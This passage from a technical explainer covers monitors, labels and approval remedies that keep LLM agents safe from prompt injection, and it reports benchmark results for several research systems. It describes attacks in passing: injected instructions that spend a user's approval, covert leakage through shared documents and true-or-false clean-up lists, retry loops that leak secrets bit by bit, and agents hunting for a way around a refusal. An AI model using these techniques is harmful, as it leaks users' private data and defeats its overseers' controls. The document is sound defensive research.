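Splitting the task across sessions can make the order of steps matter less. If the firm prepares the invoice in a separate session that returns nothing to the main one, the memo never enters the main context, and the firm can prepare the invoice first or later. Moving the search to a separate session wouldn't remove the need for approval, because the news would still be labeled untrusted when it reached the main session.

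Hidden variables could avoid that approval, because an agent that had never opened the report would still have a trusted context and could send the report to Alder using its variable name. But a web page might have distorted the report, and nobody at the firm would have read it. The partner should read a report like this anyway, so the plan should put the approval at that point and tell the partner when to expect it. Otherwise, an agent that finishes its draft on Wednesday evening may sit idle until Thursday.

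### Checking and revising the plan

A planner often doesn't know a file's label until the agent is about to open it. If a call would narrow the running label, Kravchenko and colleagues' monitor requires the agent to explicitly accept the loss of authority before the call runs. The agent could then still put off opening the memo until it has sent the report.

Some systems check the whole plan in advance. In *SPA* (2026), the planner writes a complete plan without seeing tool results. A checker then follows the labels through the plan, and a simple program that cannot add, remove or reorder steps carries it out. Before the agent has read anything, this kind of check could reject the order of steps that gets stuck. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks CaMeL's plans against temporal-logic rules, such as a rule that a review must follow the latest reading. If a plan fails, the system uses the counterexample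 to revise it. Checking in advance works less well when the next step depends on what the agent reads.

Plans also fail partway through, and replanning gives an attacker another chance to influence the plan. If a sub-agent reports that it couldn't open a file and recommends running a script instead, the planner might follow that advice. In *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a failing agent can report only a reason chosen from a fixed list, so the planner never sees the agent's own words. The planner may change only the remaining steps, and it must submit the new plan to the same policy checks as the original.

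In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, this system blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 69.8% for ControlValve, an earlier defence, and 35.0% for a system with no defence. It also completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.3% for ControlValve. The researchers built the benchmark themselves and focused it on attacks on replanning. The system's policies control which tools each agent may use and who may receive its output, so a firm would still have to add a check on what each agent has read.

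### Sharing the steps among several agents

When several agents share a task, the planner also has to decide who does what. Suppose one agent must prepare a payment and a different agent must approve it. Agent A may do either step, but agent B may only prepare. The planner has to assign preparation to B and approval to A, because if A prepares the payment, B can't approve it.

A monitor that checked only the current step would let A prepare the payment, even if the process could not then be completed. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (2015) therefore argues that the access control system must also check whether letting someone take a step would make the rest of the process impossible.

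This is the workflow satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a set of steps can be assigned to people, given who may perform each step and which steps need different people or the same person. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, give the example of a university's grant application. Four different people must write the proposal, prepare the budget, review compliance with regulations and review the accounts, and whoever reviews the accounts must also submit the application.

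Assigning steps to agents is closely related to graph colouring. Each step is a dot, each agent is a colour, and a line joins any two steps that need different agents. A colouring is valid if no line joins two dots of the same colour. A valid colouring is a valid assignment, provided each agent may perform the steps in its colour.

Wang and Li use graph colouring, a well-known hard problem, to prove that workflow satisfiability is NP-hard. No known method solves every case quickly, and one that did would also quickly solve a huge range of other hard problems. Jason Crampton had earlier published an algorithm that was supposed to be fast in every case, but Wang and Li found a mistake in it, which they confirmed with him.

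The hardness matters less in practice, because a typical process has few steps and many people who could do them. With *k* steps and *n* agents there are *n*ᵏ possible assignments, as *Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability* (2013) notes. For 5 steps and 1,000 agents, that makes 10¹⁵. Wang and Li show that most of them don't need checking if the only rules are that certain steps need different agents:

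1. Suppose at least *k* agents may perform some step. The other *k* − 1 steps use at most *k* − 1 agents, so at least one agent is always left over for this step. The planner can fill it last.
2. The planner therefore only has to search the steps that fewer than *k* agents may perform.
3. There are at most *k* such steps, each with at most *k* − 1 candidates, so there are at most (*k* − 1)ᵏ combinations to try.

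With 5 steps there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, even if the firm has a million agents. The total time is at most proportional to *k*ᵏ⁺¹*n*, where *k* is the number of steps and *n* is now the size of the whole input. Computer scientists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable, meaning the time may grow very quickly with one small number, here the number of steps, but only moderately with everything else. Wang and Li prove that the problem stays fixed-parameter tractable if some steps must also share an agent.

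A later paper, *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2012), gives an algorithm that handles longer processes. For some kinds of rule, its running time grows roughly as 3ᵏ, where *k* is the number of steps. For 10 steps, 3ᵏ is about 59,000, while *k*ᵏ⁺¹ is 100 billion.

Karapetyan, Parkes and colleagues (2016), in *Pattern-Based Approach to the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints*, solve the problem in two stages. Their program first groups the steps that should share an agent, then matches each group to an agent who may do all of its steps. Five steps can be grouped in only 52 ways, however many agents there are, and the matching is quick. In tests on artificial examples, this raised the practical limit from about 20 steps to about 50, with millions of users.

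These shortcuts work only if the rules don't depend on who the agents are. Wang and Li show that the problem is probably no longer fixed-parameter tractable if rules can use arbitrary relationships between people, such as "the reviewer must have no conflict of interest with the writer". A firm might want similar rules for agents, for example that the approver must not have read anything the preparer wrote. For a small team, a computer can try every assignment, since 5 steps and 20 agents give only 3.2 million.

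A firm that can start new sessions at will is more likely to run out of people who may give approvals than of agents. Wang and Li also ask whether a process can still finish if up to *t* people are absent, and they distinguish three cases:

- The absent people are missing from the start, and nobody else leaves.
- People may leave during the process and don't return.
- People may leave and return, with at most *t* absent at any time.

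They treat the last two as a game in which an opponent removes people before each step and the planner must always be able to continue. In general, deciding whether the planner can always win is even harder than finding one assignment, but a firm with a five-step process and three possible approvers could check every possibility. The second case also describes agents, because once a session has read a web page, it is unavailable for the rest of the task for steps that need a trusted context.

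### Telling the planner the rules

In FIDES, the model gets no sign that a call breaks a rule until the monitor refuses it, so it can't plan around the rule in advance. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES that has the rules from the start. Each tool's description states which rule applies to it, and the agent can see the label of its own context.

Prudentia also has a planning tool. Before opening a hidden variable, the agent is supposed to call this tool, explain why it needs to see the text and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. The tool acknowledges the plan without checking it, because it is only meant to make the model think before giving up authority. If opening the variable would block later steps, the agent can instead ask a second model about the text or ask the user to endorse it as trusted.

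In one test, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and the password-reset link from an email. The agent noted that after reading the untrusted text, it would only have to report back to the user, so losing authority wouldn't matter. It opened the appointments and the email without asking for endorsement and finished without human help.

The monitor still checks every call, so a bad plan can lead to extra approvals or an unfinished task but can't get around the rules.

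Kolluri and colleagues use two measures. For each task, they count the calls that fail the rules and therefore need a person's approval. The first measure, which they call the human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of these calls over all the tasks the agent completes. The second is the share of tasks completed with at most *k* approvals:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / (all tasks).

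TCR@0 is the share completed with no human help, and TCR@∞ is the share completed when a person may approve any number of calls. These are the averages over five runs of AgentDojo:

| Model | Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
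| o4-mini | Basic | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The basic agent has to ask for approval before every consequential call. The GPT-5 results are the strongest. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, Prudentia needed about one approval for every 11 tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about one for every two.

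The table also shows why earlier comparisons, which set a protected agent that got no approvals against an unprotected agent that could do anything without asking, exaggerated how much the rules hurt performance. With o3-mini, such a comparison would put FIDES at 50.1% and the basic agent at 62.5%, an apparent loss of 12.4 percentage points. But FIDES is ahead by 50.1% to 24.3% if neither agent can get approvals, and slightly ahead, by 64.3% to 62.5%, if both can get as many as they need.

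This argument assumes that a company would otherwise make the agent ask before every consequential call. A company that lets its agents act freely would still see the rules as a loss. Approvals can also catch an agent's own mistakes, such as a misread invoice, and a call that passes the label check may still contain one. No people took part in the experiment, so the researchers assumed a person would approve every call that failed the rules in a task the agent went on to complete.

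The total number of approvals can be misleading because it leaves out unfinished tasks. With the older GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 approvals and Prudentia needed 23.8, but FIDES completed 56.3% of tasks with unlimited approvals and Prudentia completed 61.4%. GPT-4o completed fewer tasks without approvals with Prudentia (42.5%) than with FIDES (50.3%). The extra instructions may confuse a weaker model more than they help it.

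Planning costs money too. With GPT-4o, the only model with complete cost figures, Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task depending on the environment, and FIDES cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents. For most office work, a few cents is much cheaper than interrupting someone.

### Putting a price on authority

Prudentia's planner has information on which calls need approval, but not on how much authority each option would use. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing the planner a price. Their agent starts with a few permissions and leases others, paying from a budget that refills slowly. The tool interface shows how much each new permission would add to the total charge and how much of the current charge is for unused permissions. The agent can return a permission early to stop paying for it.

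Ignoring a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

*s* × (total power of the leased permissions).

Permission to read a repository has power 1, permission to write has 3, and permission to administer has 9. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Under the Rule of Two, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The monitor always blocks the third property.

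In their example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It can already read public issues, which are untrusted, so *s* starts at 1.5. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access to a public repository lets the agent publish things, which adds a second property and raises *s* to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute.

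A careful agent spends six minutes reading the code to find the fault. It then requests write access, makes the fix in another six minutes and hands back both permissions. With the surcharge, the second period costs 14 units per minute, so the total is

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

An agent that requests both permissions at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 20 × 12 = 240 units. Returning both after 12 minutes would reduce this by 96 units, to 144. Requesting write access late as well would save another 51 units.

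These figures come from a simulation, with values chosen to make the behaviour easy to see. Nobody has tested whether planners respond to such prices. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a planner might ignore the prices, or save so much of its budget that it fails to finish the task. They suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer weaker permissions, agents that see prices but have no budget limit, and agents that see prices and have a budget limit.

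Agents may need the encouragement. In a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of 544 scenarios. Prudentia's results suggest that a capable model can use information about rules when it plans, but a rule that leads to a refusal may influence a model more than a price does.

The prices would also need to change for the advisory firm. They depend on which permissions the agent holds and for how long, so an agent with permission to read the firm's internal files would pay the same whether it opened one or a hundred. Handing the permission back would stop the charges but wouldn't remove the fee memo from the agent's context. A more useful price for the memo would reflect the steps that reading it would block, so it would be very high before the agent had sent Alder's report and close to zero afterwards.

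## Restoring authority after it has been lost

If the advisory agent opens the memo on fees on Thursday morning, before it has emailed Alder the finished report, the monitor will refuse the email because Alder is not one of the memo's permitted readers. No other file will get the agent past the block, though an agent that meets a refusal may well look for one, or for another tool.

### Why further reading can't clear the block

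Kravchenko and colleagues prove this for APPA, their monitor. Let the running label be (*R*, *t*), and suppose an email may go out only if all its recipients *Q* are in *R* and the trust level is at least *m*. The argument takes five steps:

1. The monitor refused the email, so either someone in *Q* is missing from *R*, or *t* is below *m*.
2. The agent reads another item, with label (*A*, *s*). The running label becomes (*R* ∩ *A*, min(*t*, *s*)).
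3. Anyone missing from *R* is also missing from *R* ∩ *A*, because an intersection never adds members.
4. If *t* is below *m*, so is min(*t*, *s*).
5. The email therefore still fails, and the same argument applies to every later read.

An agent blocked because a review is missing can regain access by getting the review. But if a rule requires that no payment has been made, an agent that has already paid can't satisfy it. A refund would only add a second entry to the record, so the blocked call needs a waiver that the firm registered in advance.

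APPA records an event only when a tool reports success, so if the bank pays but the connection drops, the record still satisfies the condition "no payment has been made". The firm has to reconcile its record with the bank's before relying on such a condition.

When APPA refuses a call, it searches for ways to make the call permissible and offers them to the agent as "remedy plans". The search always ends because there are finitely many labels and kinds of event, and it finds a remedy if the registered rules contain one. It can't find a fix outside those rules, such as an administrator adding Alder to the memo's readers.

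These are the main remedies, including the new session, which replaces the blocked agent instead of unblocking it:

| Remedy | What it changes | What the firm has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one exact call | Whether that call may run | Whoever approves it |
| Endorsement | The trust level of one piece of data | Whoever judges the data |
| Declassification | The permitted readers of one piece of data | Whoever decides on the release |
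| Trusted filter | Produces a cleaned copy with a looser label | The filter |
| Child branch | Which context the risky data enters | The form of the answer, and the decision about how to label it |
| New session | Starts a fresh running label | The labels on everything the session takes in |

A child branch has to be created before the exposure. It would have kept the memo out of the main agent's context on Thursday, but it can't remove the memo afterward.

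### Approving one exact call

The quickest way to send Alder's report is to have someone review the email and approve it. An approval in APPA covers one complete call and works only once, like the firm's payment approvals. It doesn't change the running label, so the next email to Alder needs a new approval.

The approver may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the firm registers in advance what each one may approve. In the plan for the advisory agent, the partner could approve an email written after the agent had read untrusted text, but couldn't let more people read a file. Thursday's email would need approval from someone who could do that. *Trident* (2026) describes another agent system with a similar limit. A user can approve a call beyond the current task's limits, but never beyond the root policy that an administrator wrote beforehand.

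A user's approval must cover the exact call, not just the tool. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares the two kinds of approval using the example of Alice, a user who approves each email reply. If her approval covers "the next email", an injected instruction can make the agent send her private data first. The monitor allows that email, which uses up the approval, and then refuses Alice's own reply. If her approval covers the exact reply, the injected call can succeed only by sending that same reply.

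Dongol proved that, in this example, exact approval reveals nothing extra to an attacker who sees the content and order of the messages. An attacker who can also time the messages could learn whether the private data is identical to Alice's reply, because the reply would then arrive one step early, but few firms need to worry about this.

*Agent libOS* (2026) also ties each release to the versions of the source documents, so an approval doesn't carry over to a report whose sources have changed. Like every system of this kind, it can't control what the recipient does with the message.

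Approval fails when the approver makes a mistake, and people make more mistakes when requests are frequent. Kolluri and colleagues warn that an attacker may also shape the text the approver sees. They suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't alter. Approving a call can also affect later ones. If the call records a review, that record will satisfy any later rule that requires a review.

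### Endorsing the data instead

Approving calls one by one becomes tedious when a single document leads to many of them. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list of ten items in an email. Each item needs a consequential call, and the email counts as untrusted. If the agent simply reads it, the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email as the agent opens it, the context stays trusted and the agent can do all ten without asking again. (Prudentia, their agent, chooses between the two.)

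Endorsement saves nine interruptions, but a careless endorsement lets through everything the email asks for, while a careless approval lets through only one bad call. Endorsing is also harder than approving a specific call such as "pay £4,000 to this account", because the user has to predict what the agent will do after reading the email. If an attacker had added an eleventh item at the bottom, the user would have seen it as a separate request under call-by-call approval.

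Because the context stays trusted, the monitor will also allow consequential calls beyond those for the items on the list, even if the email may have prompted them. Under the either-or policy from the FIDES experiments, the agent could even email confidential data to anyone, which is another reason to require both rules. The firm could also have the user copy the ten items into a new list and endorse only that list.

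*The LLMbda Calculus* keeps trust and secrecy separate. Its endorsement operation raises a value's trust level without changing its secrecy label. A machine-checked proof shows that no endorsement can turn a secret into public data, whatever an attacker wrote in the untrusted inputs. The either-or policy does not keep the two separate, because it accepts trust in the context as a substitute for permission to read.

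The same paper tested an agent that writes its endorsements into its plan before it sees any outside data. Running on Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 75.0% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without. On MiMo-v2.5, it completed 64.6% with endorsement and 54.2% without. The gain is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the margins of error were around 20 percentage points. Two of 1,296 attacked runs with endorsement failed the security test. Both used GPT-5.2, which the researchers didn't test without endorsement.

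Sometimes a company can avoid endorsement by taking the sensitive value from a better source. In *Trident*'s main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email to an employee, who asks the agent to deal with it, including the invoice. An attacker could have changed the account number in the email, so the monitor takes the number from the company's supplier records and caps the payment at $5,000. The email can then influence only which of three known suppliers gets paid and how much, up to the cap. A false invoice could still cost the company $5,000, but the money would go to a real supplier, who could return it.

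### Letting more people read the data

Endorsement wouldn't help on Thursday, because the memo on fees is already trusted. Alder isn't allowed to read it, and only declassification can change that. According to *Agent libOS*, earlier work groups declassification policies by what information they release, who may release it, where and when. A narrow policy for the memo might let a partner email Alder the total fee once the report is finished. Relabelling the whole memo would also release the firm's costs and margins.

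Kolluri and colleagues considered adding declassification to Prudentia but decided against it. They argue that whether private information may be sent out depends heavily on the situation, so it is better to ask about each call. This seems right for most client work, because once the firm has declassified a document for Alder, the agent can put it in any later message to Alder, including ones nobody anticipated.

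The agent's own reasons for a release shouldn't be enough to approve it, since an injected instruction can supply convincing ones. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model may identify the passages relevant to the decision, but its explanation can't authorise the release by itself.

Both endorsement and declassification work best before the agent reads the data. Afterwards, the running label may list only "partner and analyst", and the monitor can't tell from that whether Alder was removed because of the memo, another file or both. To relax the label safely, the monitor would have to keep the label of every item the agent has read in the session and recalculate the intersection with the memo's new label.

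### Filters that remove secrets

A trusted filter makes a cleaned copy of a document and gives the copy a less restrictive label. In APPA, the firm registers which labels a filter may accept and which it may produce. In one test, the agent must tell the onboarding team who Alice Chen's onboarding buddy is. The name is in a confidential personnel file, so a filter has to remove the other personal details before the agent can send it. In another test, the agent ranks candidates for promotion without seeing their gender, ethnicity or age.

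The firm has to trust the filter's code to catch everything it should remove. The filter can reliably delete a field called "age", but it is much less reliable with prose, for the same reason that client summaries are hard to sanitise.

### Rewriting the message or asking the owner

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use a language model to judge prose, but keep it apart from the agent. Their system, FlowSeal, works like this:

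1. The user or the software registers sensitive records, with their owners and the people who may receive them.
2. Ordinary code intercepts every message or shared edit. It allows those to trusted recipients and blocks those to blacklisted ones.
3. For anyone else, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text. It answers only "safe" or "blocked".
4. If the answer is "blocked", the agent can rewrite the message without the protected data or ask the owner for consent.

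The separate model doesn't receive the conversation, so a persuasive correspondent can't talk to it directly. This matters because Shim and colleagues found ways to obtain secrets without appearing to ask for them. In one, the attacker invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In another, the attacker gives the agent a list of true and false statements about someone and asks it to delete the false ones. The attacker can then learn which statements are true from what remains, even though the agent wrote nothing confidential.

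The shared-document attack leaked 52.2% of the protected items and the clean-up-request attack leaked 75.6% under an earlier defence that relied on detailed instructions to the agent. FlowSeal reduced these figures to 0.5% and 2.3%, and its leakage across all eight attacks ranged from 0% to 3.3%. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best alternative. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up-request attack leaked 34.7% of the protected facts from an agent with an advisory privacy checker and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

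These results depend heavily on the separate model's judgment, as Shim and colleagues showed by replacing it with fixed answers:

| Answer for recipients who aren't yet trusted | Items leaked through the shared document | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's judgment | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The model mostly errs on paraphrases, and sometimes blocks a harmless message that mentions a protected record. It can't protect a record that nobody registered, and this caused one leak. Shim and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could split a fact across several harmless-looking messages.

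FlowSeal was much worse at restoring authority than at withholding it. When the owner was willing to consent, only 32.7% of the legitimate disclosures reached the recipient, compared with 61.0–85.6% under the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to agents asking for consent less often. But the agents asked 0.71 times per run on average, so unless a few runs account for most of the requests, many disclosures must have failed after the agent asked.

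Consent should also be limited to particular records. FlowSeal always permits messages to trusted recipients, and an owner's consent makes a recipient trusted only for the records it covers. If a developer instead marked the recipient as trusted in general, consent to share one record would allow every record to be shared.

### Reading in a child branch

A child branch is a temporary copy of the agent that reads risky data so that the main agent, its parent, doesn't have to. In APPA, the child starts with the parent's context and running label, and what it reads narrows only its own label. Approvals given to one don't apply to the other.

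The branch can end in three ways. The parent can discard it, which leaves the parent's context and label unchanged. The child can return an ordinary answer with a label, which narrows the parent's label if the parent accepts the answer. Or the child can return a form whose fields the parent fixed before the child read anything. The form may contain yes-or-no answers, numbers within a range, choices from a list and short lists of these, but no free text.

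Discarding a child branch doesn't undo its effects outside the branch. If the child made a payment, the payment stays in the shared record, so the agent can't get around a rule against paying twice by paying through a child and then discarding it.

The monitor can check that a form has the right fields and that their values are valid, but not that the values are true. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an agent that searches files for invoices. A separate model reads each file and classifies it as an invoice or not. A malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but the file's author could have got the same result by sending a real invoice.

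A false answer matters more when legitimate data couldn't have produced the same result. If a web page can make the child agent report a trivial fault as "critical", the parent agent may wake an engineer at night. One way to limit this risk is to remove dangerous answers from the child's options. In one of APPA's tests, the child may sort emails only into "normal" and "spam", so no email can cause the child to mark it "important".

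For this reason, Kravchenko and colleagues don't trust an answer just because it has the correct form. It stays untrusted unless the firm explicitly gives it a higher trust level.

### How much a form can carry

A form also carries information, and a child that has read secrets could use it to pass some of them on. If a field has *n* possible values, it carries at most log₂ *n* bits. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent whose child reads a web page and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component. Suppose there are 10,000 possible ticket numbers, 4 severities and 8 components. The form can carry

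log₂ 10,000 + log₂ 4 + log₂ 8 ≈ 13.3 + 2 + 3 = 18.3 bits,

which corresponds to 10,000 × 4 × 8 = 320,000 different answers. If a child like this had also read Alder's price file, the ticket number alone could reveal the highest price to the nearest £100,000, for any price below £1 billion.

The parent often already knows the ticket number, so the form can omit it. That leaves 32 possible answers, or 5 bits. Three such forms can carry 15 bits, which is again enough to encode the price, so the firm needs a limit on the total as well as on each form. If the values will go to people who couldn't read the child's sources, someone also has to approve that release, because checking a form doesn't declassify its contents.

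*Trident* applies a total of this kind to the influence of untrusted data on the agent's plan. Each answer from the model that reads the data uses up part of a budget *β*. Refusals and failed queries use up a second budget *σ*, because an attacker can cause them deliberately and the planner may react to them. With everything else fixed, the attacker can choose between at most

2^(*β* + *σ*)

courses of action, and every call in each of them must still satisfy the root policy. A machine-checked proof confirms this bound. With ten bits in total, there are at most 1,024 courses. On 45 tasks in which untrusted text legitimately determines what to do next, *Trident* completed 54–74% under attack, depending on the model.

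Bits are a poor measure of harm, however. A single bit can cause damage if it determines whether the agent makes a payment.

### Starting a new session

A new session starts with a clean running label, which stays clean only if the agent doesn't reread the data that restricted the earlier session. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, clearing a conversation removes its messages and their label, but any value the program has stored keeps its own label, and sending that value to the model again restores the restriction.

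On Thursday, the firm could discard the blocked session and start another to send the report. What happens next depends on which version of the report the new session opens:

| What the new session opens | Running label afterwards | Can it email Alder? |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday's draft, saved before the agent read the memo | Partner, analyst, Alder; untrusted | Yes, once the partner approves |
| A version that the agent revised after reading the memo | Partner, analyst; untrusted | No |
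| A handover note from the blocked session, plus Wednesday's draft | Partner, analyst; untrusted | No |

The handover note is an easy mistake to make because a helpful agent will tend to tell its successor where things stand. The partner should write the new session's instructions instead. Even Wednesday's draft needs approval, because it draws on web pages and a new session doesn't make those pages more trustworthy.

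The new session must also keep the record of events. If a restart cleared the record, an agent that had already paid an invoice could pay it again.

Restarting can leak information by itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL, the system whose planner writes a program, retries failed plans in a loop outside its monitor. Each attempt starts with a clean label, even though it depends on whether the monitor blocked the previous attempt. If the blocking depends on a secret, each retry reveals one bit of the secret, and enough retries reveal all of it. A cap on restarts would limit this leak. The paper's own agent avoids most retries by testing its program in a simulated world and running it on real data only after it works there.

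### What the remedies achieved in tests

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of these, 3,600 came from AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 security tasks, and 3,000 from Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that the researchers wrote. In half the episodes, the agent's instructions encouraged it to take shortcuts and follow directions it found in data. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes in which APPA's rules were active. The agents completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks, depending on the model, benchmark and instructions.

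On the company tasks, the researchers also removed some of the remedies from the agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Version | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive rules | 90.5% | 33.0% |
| APPA with all remedies | 88.0% | 0% |
| APPA without child branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| APPA without remedy plans | 35.0% | 0% |

With all its remedies, APPA reduced task completion by only 2.5 percentage points. The versions with fewer remedies were just as secure but much less useful. The two losses in usefulness overlap, so adding them wouldn't give the remedies' combined contribution. The researchers ran the complete version earlier than the reduced ones, which makes the comparison a little less exact.

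Kravchenko and colleagues also compared APPA with two configurations of FIDES, which they built with Microsoft's Agent Framework. On the company tasks, these configurations completed 36–46% and let 26–35% of attacks through. These results are weak evidence about FIDES in general, because the policies it was given didn't include Bench-Corp's rules about exact recipients, the order of steps or sending something only once. The researchers say the comparison is specific to these configurations.

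FIDES completed more tasks than APPA in some cases. On AgentThreatBench with DeepSeek and normal instructions, the simpler FIDES configuration completed 87 of 120 tasks, while APPA completed 77. One attack succeeded against FIDES and none against APPA. When the instructions encouraged shortcuts, the two FIDES configurations each completed 89 tasks and APPA completed 83, but attacks succeeded in 36 episodes with one FIDES configuration and 30 with the other.

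APPA fell furthest behind on tasks that involve the agent's memory. With normal instructions, it completed 71 of 150 across the three models, while the simpler FIDES configuration completed all 150. That configuration didn't check what passed from memory to the user, so it let through 103 of 150 memory attacks when the instructions encouraged shortcuts. Some of APPA's failures resulted from its forms. In three tasks, the agent often gave a correct answer from a fixed list but failed because the scoring program required a particular phrase.

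No attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes, but this is weaker evidence than the number suggests because the episodes repeat the same 44 task designs. The tests also assume that every tool describes its data correctly. Bench-Corp's tasks exercise the mechanisms that APPA provides, so the remedies would probably matter less in typical office work.

### Approvals that never expire

All these remedies are supposed to be narrow exceptions. Many coding agents do the opposite and save a user's approvals for later, to avoid asking the same question twice. Reading narrows what an agent may do, but each saved approval widens it, so if history *h′* continues *h*,

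*P(h) ⊆ P(h′)*.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, measured how quickly this happens. They worked out how four coding agents save approvals and applied those rules to harmless command-line tasks. They then took actions from other tasks that would need approval in a fresh installation, and counted how many would now run without a question:

| Agent | What one saved approval covers | Actions that no longer need approval after 64 tasks |
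|---|---|---|
| Goose | Every use of the same tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Every command with the same root | 84% |
| Codex | Every command with the same opening part | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one task. Gemini CLI went from 12% after one task to 44% after two. Each approval was reasonable for the task, but a user who approves one harmless command in Goose has in effect approved every later command that uses the same tool.

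Codex and OpenCode had nearly the same results even though OpenCode's approvals are narrower, because the results also depend on how often later tasks repeat earlier commands. An office agent that sends similar emails every day might accumulate authority faster than these figures suggest.

Exact matching slows the growth but doesn't solve the problem, because a saved approval can outlast the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same command can have a different effect once the files it uses have changed. At the advisory firm, permission to email the latest draft to Alder would be reasonable on Thursday but dangerous a week later, when the latest draft might be about another client. The firm should let approvals expire when the task ends. If the partner keeps approving the same harmless action, an administrator can add it to the written policy, where others can review it.

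## Measuring safety and the cost to users

A monitor that refused every call would prevent every leak, but the agent could do no work. A firm judging its rules therefore has to measure both the harm they prevent and the work they stop.

### What to record

The firm should record six things:

- Forbidden outcomes reached, such as a secret that arrives at someone who may not read it, or a payment without a valid approval.
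- Legitimate tasks refused, where the monitor blocks a call that the firm's policy allows, often because a label is wrong or missing.
- Tasks left unfinished because authority ran out, where each refusal was correct but the agent had read things in an order that blocked a later step.
- Approvals per task, including tasks that the agent never finished.
- Extra time and tokens, which are the small units of text that model providers charge for.
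- Staff hours spent writing and correcting labels and rules.

Forbidden outcomes are best judged by what happened. Kravchenko and colleagues inspected the files and messages that existed after each run instead of asking a language model to judge the agent's behaviour. With this method, a blocked attempt doesn't count as harm, and a leak counts even if the agent reports that all went well.

Evaluations should count wrongful refusals and lost authority separately, because better labels fix the first and better planning fixes the second. A single refusal rate can hide the cause. Jing's system, for example, refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks because its gate and sandbox had different limits. Prudentia's two measures cover approvals and completed tasks, but not the work of labelling.

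In an invented example, the advisory firm gives an agent the same 200 tasks twice, once with a static permission list and once with history-dependent rules. In 40 of the tasks, an obvious next step would break a rule. The other 160 are ordinary work.

| Measure (all numbers invented) | Static list | History-dependent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcomes in risky tasks | 14/40 = 35% | 1/40 = 2.5% |
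| Ordinary tasks completed | 140/160 = 87.5% | 124/160 = 77.5% |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly refused | 0 | 8/160 = 5% |
| Ordinary tasks unfinished because authority ran out | 0 | 14/160 = 8.8% |
| Ordinary tasks that failed for other reasons | 20/160 = 12.5% | 14/160 = 8.8% |
| Approvals per task | 20/200 = 0.1 | 100/200 = 0.5 |
| Agent's running time | 400 hours | 460 hours (+15%) |
| Tokens | 600 million | 660 million (+10%) |
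| Staff time on labels | 0 | 25 hours, or 7.5 minutes per task |

Dividing the one forbidden outcome by all 200 tasks instead of by 40 would give a rate of 0.5% rather than 2.5%, making the system look five times safer. Even the 2.5% is very uncertain, because one failure in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

The rules blocked 22 ordinary tasks but reduced the number completed by only 16, because some of the blocked tasks would have failed anyway. Labelling took 25 hours of staff time, while 100 approvals at a minute each would take less than two hours. If 20 of the 25 hours went on setting up the labels and five on corrections, and corrections continued at the same rate, labelling time would fall to an average of about two minutes per task after 2,000 tasks.

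### What zero successful attacks shows

Kravchenko and colleagues saw no successful attack in 1,320 episodes with APPA's rules active. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none succeed in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 1,320 attempts, this gives about 0.23%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

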